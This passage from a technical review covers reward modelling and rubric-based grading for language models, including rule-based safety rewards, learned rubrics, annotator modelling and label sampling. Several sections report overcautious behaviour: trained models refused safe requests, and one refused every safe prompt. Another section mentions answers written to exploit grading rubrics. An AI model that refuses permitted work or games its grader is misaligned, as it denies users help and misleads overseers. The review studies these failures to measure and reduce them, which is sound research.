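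The table also splits F1 into safety and avoidance of over-refusal, but the two headings look swapped. As printed, the model with all the human data almost never refused a safe request and was unsafe a quarter of the time, the opposite of what happened with the large models. According to the text, adding the rule-based reward to the human-data reward model cut over-refusals by 16%, but the column that rises by 16 points, from 75.3% to 91.7%, is headed as safety. Swapping the headings leaves F1 unchanged and makes most rows agree with the text, although the rows for a reward model trained on outdated safety data agree only as printed.

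With the headings swapped, the model trained on 518 human-labelled replies was about as safe as the one with the rule-based reward (94.9% against 94.5%) but refused 28.5% of safe requests, compared with 6.3%. Mu and colleagues describe it as slightly worse on both measures, but by these figures it was no worse on safety and much worse on refusals. They suggest that the reward model had too few examples to learn where to stop refusing. They also call the comparison a ballpark estimate because different people labelled the two sets.

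Better use of the same labels does not by itself explain the gap between 81.5 and 94.1, for two further reasons. First, the rule-based run also had thousands of synthetic replies and a grader the size of GPT-4, which scored every reply during training. Second, the model trained on all the human data, over 20,000 rated replies, reached only 85.7, less than the model with no safety data at all, and a shortage of labels cannot explain that. The model learned caution from the human data, and the labelling instructions had not balanced that caution well.

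More than half of the improvement over the helpfulness-only model appears without any rule-based reward. Training on the synthetic ideal replies alone raised F1 from 89.9 to 92.3, and adding the reward raised it to 94.1. The exact split is uncertain because the standard errors are about one point and each setting was trained only once, but a good part of the result came from the pretrained model's ability to write a proper refusal from a description. The reward contributed most to style, which stayed at zero without it.

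The results for hand-set weights partly support the case for simple weights. Two hand-set versions, one with weights ten times larger than the other, both match the fitted weights on F1 to within noise. But only 2.9% of refusals had the right style with the smaller weights, compared with 67.5% with the larger ones. As in the bomb example, a set of weights can rank replies correctly on its own and still be too small to outweigh the model it is added to. Mu and colleagues found that hand-set weights generally led to more refusals of safe requests, though the larger ones also made the model safer. Fitting was mainly needed to find the right strength, which required no human labels.

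Adding the rules also corrected undesirable tendencies in reward models. F1 rose from 85.7 to 93.9 with the reward model trained on human safety data, and from 87.7 to 94.2 with the one trained on outdated data. The researchers limit their claims to behaviour that can be broken into clear, easily judged rules. Essay quality can't be broken down this way, though a rule could still forbid slang while human preferences decide the rest. They also warn that using a language model instead of people to judge safety reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases.

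### Sparrow: the same idea with human labels

Two years earlier, DeepMind had built its rules into a reward by having people label violations. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot with 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each paid rater received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it had. DeepMind used these labels to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that a dialogue violates a given rule.

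Sparrow's training reward was the average of all the rule scores plus the score of an ordinary preference model, after rescaling each to a common spread. Every rule therefore had the same weight, and nobody checked whether the sum ranked replies correctly. Mu and colleagues added that check. They also point out that Sparrow used more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Replacing those conversations with prompts requires a strong grader, and OpenAI's two smallest models would have been too weak.

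Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. It did badly on rules about insults, stereotypes, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that persuasive search results misled the model. They had also collected less data for these rules, partly to spare raters from spending hours provoking insults, which a prompted grader doesn't require.

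DeepMind's experiments also provide some of the best evidence for narrow criteria. When two raters judged the same dialogues, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.53 if they had answered questions about specific harms and 0.37 if they had judged harmfulness in general. The researchers then trained two classifiers on about 375 dialogues. One is given a rule and predicts whether a dialogue breaks it, and the other predicts whether a dialogue breaks any rule. The rule-specific classifier scored a violating dialogue above a harmless one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general classifier. With half the data the figures were 81% and 69%, so the rule-specific classifier did better with fewer than 200 dialogues than the general one did with all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the rule-specific classifier, because it was trained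 on a separate label for each rule and with a different method.

### After 2024

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had used rule-based rewards since GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to go on using them. By August 2025 it had described two newer methods. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reports that the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of the safety policies and trained them to reason about it before answering. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, then changed the reward for GPT-5 to a product:

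reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A safety score of 0 makes the reward 0, whereas if the scores were added, a very helpful answer could make up for some forbidden content. A refusal can still count as helpful if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative.

The change also removes the division into requests to refuse and requests to fulfil. Yuan and colleagues show why that division was fragile. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question sounded like engineering, but refused a reworded request for the same details. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, the new training made replies safer where a request could be innocent or harmful, and kept safety similar elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which followed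 in October, both put safe completions first under model safety. The newer reward is harder to inspect because it gives a person two broad scores to examine instead of a dozen or more narrow answers, and leaves the grader to judge how serious a violation is.

Other researchers have kept the itemised form, usually with weights set by hand. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) explicitly follows the style of Mu and colleagues. A safe reply to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points, answering a sensitive but acceptable prompt earns 1.0, and each faulty attempt to look up a safety rule subtracts 0.4. The total becomes zero if the model fabricates a lookup. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds three weighted terms to a main safety reward and gets its best safety results when the weights are equal. Its graders receive written scoring guidelines, which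 brought their scores closer to human annotations.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, remove the weights altogether. They object that in OpenAI's method a language model still decides whether a rule is satisfied, and that this decision is opaque. In their system, a language model records a topic and nine yes-or-no attributes for each prompt and reply. Eight written rules turn this record into one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which of two replies is better. Anyone can recompute the preference from the stored record, and a theorem prover has confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that these checks do not ensure that the language model's entries are correct.

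Training on 465 pairs labelled this way reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 45.2% to 40.8%, while refusals of toxic ones fell from 86.1% to 85.0%. Consistent rules can still be wrong. For example, one of the eight rules gives the worst verdict, harmful compliance, to any substantive answer to a how-to request on a sensitive topic, and no attribute records whether the answer is dangerous. A reply that withholds dangerous details and offers safe general guidance, as GPT-5 learned to do, would rank below a flat refusal.

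## Learning the criteria from a small set of human judgements

Mu and colleagues could write their criteria by hand because OpenAI already had a policy on refusals. Many developers have no such policy, only a few dozen texts, such as travel plans or product descriptions, each with a rating or a thumbs up or down. A thumbs-down shows that someone disliked a text, but not why. In that case, a language model proposes criteria, and the developers use the human labels to choose which ones to keep.

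Seventy yes-or-no preferences hold at most 70 bits, roughly the information in nine typed characters. If a method turns them into a page of guidelines, nearly all of its content comes from the pretrained model and the responses that model read.

### Weighting candidates by their correlation with the ratings

Ryan and colleagues designed AutoMetrics for developers with fewer than 100 ratings. A language model first writes 17 candidate metrics for the task. In ten of them, a grader judges a single criterion. In another five it uses a fuller rubric, in one it is given rated examples, and in one it is given an automatically tuned prompt. The method adds 48 metrics from earlier research, then searches written descriptions of all the candidates for the 30 that best suit the task. It scores every rated example with all 30.

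Ordinary least squares would do badly here, because there may be almost as many candidates as ratings, and many of the candidates measure nearly the same thing. AutoMetrics uses partial least squares instead. Let X be the table of standardised scores, with a row for each example and a column for each candidate, and let y be the human ratings. The method finds the weights w, with squares that sum to 1, that maximise

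cov(Xw, y)²

It then multiplies the combined score t = Xw by a single coefficient, β = tᵀy / tᵀt, to predict the ratings.

The solution w is proportional to Xᵀy, so each candidate's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. Dana and Dawes had recommended such weights as an alternative to regression. Suppose two candidates have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and correlations of 0.40 and 0.36 with the ratings. Least squares gives them weights of 0.59 and −0.21, which penalises a quality that people like. The 0.04 gap between their correlations with the ratings could easily be luck in a sample of 57, and reversing it would swap the signs of the weights. Partial least squares gives weights of 0.74 and 0.67. Its drawback is that two copies of one criterion both get full weight, which is part of the problem of overlapping rules.

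AutoMetrics keeps the five candidates with the largest weights and refits them. It then drops any generated measure with a negative weight, since the language model wrote these measures to reward good qualities.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. They measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The middle two columns use Qwen3-32B as the grader, except where the best alternative needed no grader.

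| Task | Examples in dataset | Best alternative | AutoMetrics | AutoMetrics with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 360 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Helpfulness of a chatbot | 20,324 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Product descriptions | 100 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Accepting code completions | 5,204 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Travel plans | 72 | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

With Qwen, AutoMetrics came first on every task, but its lead was large only on product descriptions, and even there the confidence intervals overlapped. Combining measures did not always help. On the development data, the best single measure did about as well as five combined on chatbot helpfulness and slightly better on travel plans.

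To find out how many ratings the method needs, the researchers varied the training set from 5 examples to as many as 640 on the three larger datasets. Performance levelled off at about 80 examples, which fits Dawes's rule of thumb of 75 to 100 labels for five predictors, but the level it reached differed widely between datasets. On code completions, tau was 0.15, which means that the scores ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. More labels did not improve this, presumably because none of the candidates captured why programmers accept a suggestion.

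The travel task had just 37 training examples, and with GPT-4o-mini the result was no better than chance. This is because regression gives weight to irrelevant metrics that happen to correlate with the ratings. In a sample of 37, an irrelevant metric typically has a chance correlation of about 0.17, and the best of 30 independent ones will usually reach almost 0.4. Ryan and colleagues suspect the library metrics, because removing them raised tau on the travel development data from 0.33 to 0.43. Their software therefore uses only generated metrics when a developer has fewer than 80 examples. They also found that metrics written for one grader work less well with another, so a developer who changes the grader should repeat the procedure.

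The researchers also tried AutoMetrics as a reward for an airline-assistance agent, which initially solved 60% of 25 test tasks. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 other tasks, labelled each run with its true outcome, and trained AutoMetrics on those labels. AutoMetrics proposed five measures and dropped two because they had negative weights. An optimiser then improved the agent using either the remaining three measures or the true reward. Averaged over five trials, the agent reached 72% with the learned measures and 68% with the true reward. The difference is one task in 25, well within the error margins, so the result is best read as a tie. The labels came from a program rather than from people, and the 200 runs covered only 25 tasks.

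### A criterion from every preference pair

A preference pair shows the language model a better reply, which it would have to guess from a thumbs-down. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) treat learning from such pairs as a search for at most n written principles that let a language model reproduce as many of the original preferences as possible. They prompt a model for candidate principles, group similar ones, keep one from each group, test those against the labels and discard the ones that do badly.

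Xie and colleagues developed this approach into Auto-Rubric, which tests each criterion as soon as the model has written it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Take ten preference pairs.
2. For each pair, show Qwen3-32B the prompt and both responses, and ask for criteria that explain why people preferred one of them.
3. Have the grader choose between the responses using only those criteria. If it picks the wrong one, ask for a revision, up to ten times.
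4. Add the new criteria to those kept from earlier batches, and select a varied subset.
5. Repeat until two batches in a row add almost nothing new.
6. Organise the surviving criteria under five headings.

On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, step 3 raised the share of pairs explained by their own criteria from 86.1% to 95.8%. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the preferences, the share reached 99.2%, probably because a model's preferences are more consistent than people's.

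For step 4, an embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. The coding rate measures how much space m such vectors span:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

The columns of E are the vectors, and ε is a tolerance, here 0.5. For vectors of length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises the rate to 1.10, while adding a copy of the first leaves it at 0.80. If the set already holds two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of one of them lowers the rate to 1.07. At each step, the algorithm adds the criterion that raises the rate most, and it stops when the gain becomes too small.

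The gain turned negative in the sixth batch and stayed low in the seventh, so the process ended after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria. Xie and colleagues conclude that a compact set of principles governs human preferences and that the remaining data mostly repeats them. The stopping rule doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it uses only distances between wordings, with no labels or measure of accuracy. The coding rate also can't exceed 2 when ε is 0.5 and the vectors have length 1. Fifty criteria with nothing in common already reach 1.92, so later ones add little however original they are. The negative gain does show that the new criteria had become repetitive, but that could also be because the language model couldn't generate more distinct ones.

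Repeating the whole procedure five times on different samples of pairs gives better evidence. The standard deviation of accuracy was less than half a point on each test, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of 70 pairs.

### What the 70 pairs added

Most of Auto-Rubric's accuracy came from the grader, but Auto-Rubric still beat the network that Liu and colleagues had trained from the same model. The next table shows this comparison and several others, with averages over RewardBench 2 and three similar tests.

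| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, five labelled pairs in the prompt | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.7% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama-3.1-8B, 40M version | 86.5% | 90.9% |

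The trained network that Auto-Rubric beat was a weak baseline, averaging only 0.2 points more than the same Qwen model with no training as a scorer and no rubric. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs, of which 26 million passed their curation, and the strongest network in the comparison has the larger number in its name. That network scores higher than every rubric-guided grader that Xie and colleagues tested, including Claude 4 Sonnet at 88.9% and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 at 89.3%. The trained networks also need less computation to run. On RewardBench 2, the rubric-guided grader judged each case ten times and took a majority vote.

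Auto-Rubric's verification loop and coding rate gained little over the older method, Inverse Constitutional AI. With Qwen3-8B, their averages differ by 0.15 points. Inverse Constitutional AI leads by a point with the 14-billion-parameter version, and Auto-Rubric leads by 2.7 with the 32-billion version. In a separate test on RewardBench 2, the 32-billion model scored 75.6% with no rubric, 79.1% with a random selection of the induced criteria, and 82.3% with criteria selected by coding rate. So just over half of the total improvement came from having induced criteria at all.

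The finished rubric's headings suggest why. They are factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, thorough coverage, and faithfulness to context, which an editor could have listed without seeing any preferences. The hand-written prompt in the table achieved 4.6 of the 6.5 points on RewardBench 2 without any of the 70 labels. On the original RewardBench, however, that prompt lowered the score from 92.9% to 85.6%, whereas the learned rubric raised it slightly.

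General headings help because the grader interprets them for each case. One programming task required a function that returned a pair, but a response returned a list of numbers. Qwen missed this error without the rubric and caught it under the compliance heading, which doesn't mention code. The rubric seems to work mainly by reminding the grader to look for problems it can already detect. It helps most where a quick overall judgement is unreliable. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 56.9% to 82.4% on a set of ambiguous cases, but gained only half a point on mathematics.

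*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found a similar pattern with images. Rubrics learned from a few labelled pairs made existing models 1.7 to 6.3 points more accurate at judging them. The paper attributes the earlier errors to the lack of a structured way to apply knowledge, not to a lack of knowledge.

A model trained on the readable rubric's choices did score higher than one trained on a conventional network's choices, after a correction for length and formatting. Xie and colleagues used their grader to choose between pairs of responses, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the choices. On Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, it won 54.2% of comparisons before the correction and 57.0% after it. A model trained on a Skywork network's choices won 55.1% and 50.3%. Conciseness is one of the rubric's criteria, which may explain the difference, although the Skywork figures come from another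 research group's experiment.

### A separate prediction for each annotator

AutoMetrics and Auto-Rubric both treat human ratings as if one person had given them. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) do not make this assumption in *LLM-RUBRIC*. They studied conversations in which a chatbot answers questions about Microsoft Azure, and wrote nine questions to ask about each one. One asks how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4. The other eight cover naturalness, redundancy, conciseness, efficiency and four aspects of the chatbot's use of sources.

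Twenty-four professional annotators rated 250 synthetic conversations, usually with three annotators per conversation, producing 741 sets of ratings. Thirteen of the annotators later held and rated 223 real conversations, which served as the test set. GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions about every conversation, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each possible answer.

A small neural network turns these probabilities, x, into a prediction for annotator a:

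z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x])

z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁])

probabilities of a's answers = softmax((V + Vᵃ)[1; z₂])

W₁, W₂ and V are the same for everyone, while the matrices marked a are corrections for an individual person. If someone rarely gives a 4, or cares more than others about citations, the corrections can reflect that. The network first learns to predict the answers to all nine questions, then trains further to predict satisfaction alone.

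When the grader judged satisfaction directly, its root-mean-square error on the real conversations was 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from guessing the average rating every time. Correcting that single answer for each annotator reduced the error to 0.78. With all nine questions, the error was 0.42 on the real conversations and 0.40 on held-out synthetic ones. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that their method explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings.

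That conclusion conflicts with the reported correlation between predicted and actual satisfaction, which is 0.40 on the synthetic conversations. If ratings typically lie 0.82 points from their mean, the smallest possible error is 0.82 × √(1 − 0.40²) = 0.75, nearly twice the reported figure. The results for the single-question version fit this formula to within rounding. Either the researchers computed the correlations for the full method differently, for instance separately for each annotator, or one set of figures is wrong. The rise in correlation from 0.20 to 0.40 is the more cautious measure of the improvement.

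The comparisons within the experiment are still informative. Removing the personal corrections raised the error on real conversations from 0.42 to 0.60, more than removing any single question did. Removing the question about whether citations were present raised it to 0.57, while removing the one about redundancy made no difference. When the researchers gave the network the annotator's answers to the other eight questions, the correlation on real conversations rose from 0.35 to 0.72. So the questions covered much of what made users satisfied, and the bigger weakness was GPT-3.5's answers to them. Its answers on conciseness and efficiency had almost no correlation with people's. A stronger grader might therefore improve the predictions more than extra ratings would.

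A reader can inspect the nine questions and the grader's answers, but not how the network combines them. Even the smallest version has over 10,000 weights, because every annotator has a full set of corrections. Hashemi and colleagues stop training early to avoid overfitting. A new annotator would also have to rate some conversations first, and those in the study rated 31 synthetic ones on average.

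### Generated criteria against human-written ones

None of these experiments compares the learned criteria with those people wrote for the same prompts. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on 1,147 preference pairs. For each prompt, two people independently wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, usually into four to six items. The same grader then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one.

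| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Graders scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own. Gemini-3-Flash scored 56.8% with Auto-Rubric and 56.4% with no rubric. Auto-Rubric's lists contained only 40% of the human criteria, and 76% of its items matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call such items hallucinations, though some may be sensible points that the annotators left out. Generating 32 rubrics instead of 4 didn't help.

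One prompt asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the calculation, so the grader preferred a response that assumed 3%. Graders also made mistakes when the criteria were good. One grader noted that both responses failed an essential requirement, then chose the response that met more of the other requirements.

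The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers chose the pairs. They favoured pairs where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, or where the reasoning hid errors. Without a rubric, some graders scored below chance. Human and generated rubrics will differ less on ordinary pairs. The two approaches also use different amounts of human work. People wrote several thousand criteria for RubricBench, each for a particular prompt, whereas Auto-Rubric derives one general rubric from 70 labels.

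Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, closed almost the whole gap without human-written criteria. With the same grader, GPT-OSS-120B, their method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, human rubrics 83.1% and the grader's own rubrics 59.0%. They argue that language models write poor criteria because they describe good answers in general. "Is clear and complete" is true of both responses in a close pair. Their method instead asks what distinguishes the two, and collects the answers in a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For each new prompt x, a small network selects six of them, and the comparison of responses a and b is

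F(x, a, b) = α₁(x)w₁z₁ + … + α₆(x)w₆z₆

where z is the grader's verdict on which response better meets a criterion, w is the criterion's general weight, and α is its relevance to this prompt. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss. It concentrates on pairs that the current formula gets wrong or barely right, and a language model writes further near-misses to make the task harder.

But this took 36,591 preference pairs, more than 500 times as many as Auto-Rubric used. The extra data mattered for the weights as well as the criteria. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, so equal weights are a poor choice for a large bank of specialised rules. Sun and colleagues took the training pairs from HelpSteer3, which is also a source of RubricBench. They removed overlapping texts, but the method could still have learned habits specific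 to HelpSteer3's annotators.

It also did not rediscover the human criteria. The learned and human rubrics led to different results on 27% of the pairs, and in those cases each was right about equally often. Human rubrics were still much better on safety, scoring 92.5% against 83.8%. On three general tests of reward models, the learned criteria raised GPT-OSS-120B's average only from 87.0% to 87.2%, while a Skywork network reached 90.3%.

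Without any preference labels, progress has been slower. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates five draft rubrics for each prompt and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. Language models then look for omissions, and the method removes criteria that weaker responses meet more often. It got 59.8% of RubricBench pairs right, counting only those with clearly different scores, and five other methods got between 52% and 59%. On four other benchmarks, its rankings of responses had an average correlation of 0.43 with rankings by expert rubrics, up from 0.36 for a single draft. On two of these, it also had expert reasoning or example answers to work from. Tkachenko and colleagues expect better models to write better rubrics but recommend that experts always review the output.

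A few human-written criteria help a lot on such hard pairs. With two human criteria per prompt, chosen at random from the full list, Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% on RubricBench, compared with 58.0% when it used a complete rubric of its own. But somebody has to write these criteria for every prompt. To reuse existing work, *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) finds human rubrics for similar prompts and shows them to the model as examples. On medical questions, models without such help missed many of the detailed clinical criteria that doctors had written, and the retrieved examples brought their rubrics closer to the doctors' than fixed examples did.

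## Choosing which examples to label and which to keep for testing

Human labels are most useful on cases the pretrained grader gets wrong, which are often rare. Suppose 2% of an assistant's refusals lecture the user. A random sample of 200 refusals will contain about four lectures, and about one such sample in eleven will contain one or none. If the grader catches three of four lectures, its true detection rate could be from 30% to 95%. Most of the other 196 labels only confirm that the grader can recognise an ordinary refusal.

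Such a sample can also make a useless grader look good, because one that never reports a lecture is right 98% of the time. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a real case in which a language model's safety-risk labels matched the author's on 72% of rows, but on none of the 11 rows the author marked as risky. Giving every row the most common label would have matched 80%.

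### Stratified and boundary sampling

A stratified sample divides the material into groups, called strata, and takes a chosen number of examples from each. The simplest strata are the categories of a policy. Mu and colleagues generated their gold set to cover all their safety categories and propositions, since a random sample of chatbot traffic would contain very few requests about self-harm.

Each criterion also needs replies that meet it and replies that break it. A developer can't be sure which replies do which before labelling them, so they have to pick likely examples using the grader's own verdict or a keyword search, or have a language model write replies with a particular fault. Deliberate faults are easy to produce but may be more obvious than real ones.

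Cases near the boundary of a criterion show whether the grader applies it correctly. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" contains an alarming word but is a harmless question about software. It comes from XSTest, a public set of prompts that Mu and colleagues used to look for needless refusals. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. It adds 48 answerable questions for comparison, 36 of them made to look like the unanswerable ones.

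Developers can find more boundary cases by looking for replies where the grader's probability is close to 0.5, or where two graders disagree. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), two language models classified research papers, and people reviewed 34 papers where the models disagreed about relevance. The reviewers agreed with the study's main model on 29 of them. Both methods miss mistakes that one grader makes confidently and the other shares, so developers should still label some randomly chosen cases.

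### Weighting the sample back

Oversampling rare cases distorts any rate calculated from the sample. Suppose the grader flags 200 of 10,000 refusals as lectures, and people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. They find 80 lectures in the flagged group and one in the other. The raw sample suggests that 40% of refusals are lectures and that the grader catches 80 out of 81. To estimate the true rate, each stratum's rate has to count in proportion to the stratum's share of the population:

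overall rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

W is a stratum's share of the population and p is the rate in its labelled sample. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.6%, or 258 lectures. The grader flagged about 160 of those, so it catches 62% of them rather than 99%.

Even the 62% is uncertain, because 98 of the estimated lectures depend on a single labelled reply. The true number of unflagged lectures could be from about 20 to over 500. The next labels should therefore go mainly to unflagged replies, even though most will be dull.

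*Whose Safety?* followed this procedure when it used a second model to check the first. It checked all 254 papers that focused on race but only samples of the more common kinds, then weighted the agreement rates to represent the whole collection. Mu and colleagues' gold set can't be weighted this way, because a language model wrote the replies and nobody knows how often similar ones occur in real use. The weights matter for reporting an error rate or choosing a threshold, but a developer who only wants to find and fix a prompt's mistakes can ignore them.

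### The refusals missing from OpenAI's data

A dataset can cover every category and still lack an important combination of prompt and reply. Mu and colleagues found this in the human safety data for their comparison model. The annotators' instructions called for varied replies to each prompt but did not specify how many of the prompts that deserved an answer should also have a refusal, which would get a low rating, and only a third of those prompts had one.

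The training prompts included 2,679 that called for a firm refusal and 2,679 that called for an answer. If nearly all the prompts that called for a refusal came with a well-rated one, the reward model's training data contained about 2,700 good refusals and 900 bad ones, which fits the three-to-one ratio Mu and colleagues report. The reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost the same as helpful answers. The language model trained on those scores refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

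Counting the good and bad refusals before training would have exposed the problem. Checking individual labels would not have revealed it, since each rating could be correct. A test made up only of dangerous prompts would also have missed it, because the model got a perfect score on safety.

For the repair, the researchers wrote about 50 refusals. For every prompt that deserved an answer, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal replies with one of these refusals. They did not need new ratings, because their policy already counted refusing a safe request as a bad reply. The retrained model no longer refused everything, though it remained overcautious.

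The mix of training prompts matters even when a rule-based reward supplies the scores. Mu and colleagues initially trained their models on only about a quarter as many prompts for soft refusals as for compliance, and the models were poor at the style of soft refusals. Increasing the number of soft-refusal prompts to match improved the style without harming the other safety measures.

### Active selection

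In active learning, a developer trains a rough model on a few labels, uses it to decide which labels to request next, and then retrains it. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a reward model. The model scores a response on ten named concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness and readability, and adds up the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. The ten scores are called a bottleneck because the reward can use nothing else about the response.

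The method requests one judgement at a time, such as which of two responses is more truthful, without asking about the other nine concepts. To choose the judgements, it estimates how much each would teach the model:

expected information gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

Here p is the probability that one response is better on the concept, the averages are over plausible versions of the model, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin. If every version gives a probability of 0.5, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero, because the answer would not help choose between the versions. If half the versions give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each version alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the answer would show which versions are wrong. Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which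 would make every gain zero or negative.

In each round, Laguna and colleagues requested 320 judgements and retrained the model. Across five repetitions, this rule improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than random selection. Choosing the judgements with the highest predicted variance made little difference. They show the saving in labels only as curves, without giving a number. The model's accuracy at predicting the preferred response was about the same under every method, so the gain was in interpretability.

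The experiment used no human labels. GPT-4o made the concept judgements, and the researchers calculated the overall preferences from them with a linear formula. People's answers are noisier, and a selection rule that favours uncertain cases may pick many on which people disagree. The size of the rounds also matters when few judgements are available. A developer who can collect only 320 in total would use them all in the first round, when the model has had little training to guide the selection.

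The choice of pretrained model also mattered. In their main experiment, Laguna and colleagues represented the responses with Llama 2, which was released before the dataset. When they switched to Llama 3, extra concept labels brought little or no improvement. They suspect that Llama 3 had seen the dataset during pretraining, but it may also have represented the concepts better. Either would mean that Llama 3 already contained most of the information the labels could have added.

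### How much a small test can show

If a grader is right on a share p of n independent test items, the standard error of p is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Mu and colleagues set aside 44 hard refusals for testing. An accuracy of 90% on 44 items has a standard error of 4.5 points, so two prompts that differ by five points could easily be equally good. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 items. The uncertainty is even larger for a fault that occurs in only a few of the 44.

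People often add and subtract two standard errors to get a 95% interval, but this works badly for small samples and high scores. With 38 correct answers out of 40, the upper end would be 102%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 38 out of 40, it runs from about 83% to 99%.

*ImpossibleRubrics* includes a calibration check of the Oracle, the language model that its main experiments use to decide whether an answer makes claims that the evidence does not support. One of the benchmark's authors judged 40 answers without seeing the Oracle's verdicts and agreed with 38 of them. The Oracle had flagged 14 of the answers and passed 26, with one disagreement in each group. By the author's labels, 14 answers were violations, and the Oracle flagged 13 of them, or 93%. But if it flags only 10% of answers in use, and the disagreement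 rate within each group stays the same, it catches about 73% of violations.

In a later experiment, Qin and colleagues replaced only the Oracle and kept the same 45 rubrics, the answers written to exploit them and the scores. The share of rubrics judged to have been exploited was 33% with Claude Opus 5 (the original Oracle), 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. Nobody knows which is closest to the truth. The earlier check doesn't settle this, because its 38 agreements concerned other answers and it used a single rater, so it can't show whether a second person would have agreed.

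Test items that depend on each other leave still more uncertainty. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly on 60% of 92 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 50% to 70%, with chance at its lower end. But the pairs came from only 50 proposals, some of which appeared in up to ten pairs, so misjudging one proposal could lower a model's score by several points. If this overlap halved the effective number of pairs, the interval would widen to about 46% to 74%.

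The estimate for human researchers is 77%, plus or minus about nine points. It is based on 85 pairs and uses a simulated comparison because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, the estimate is 83%.

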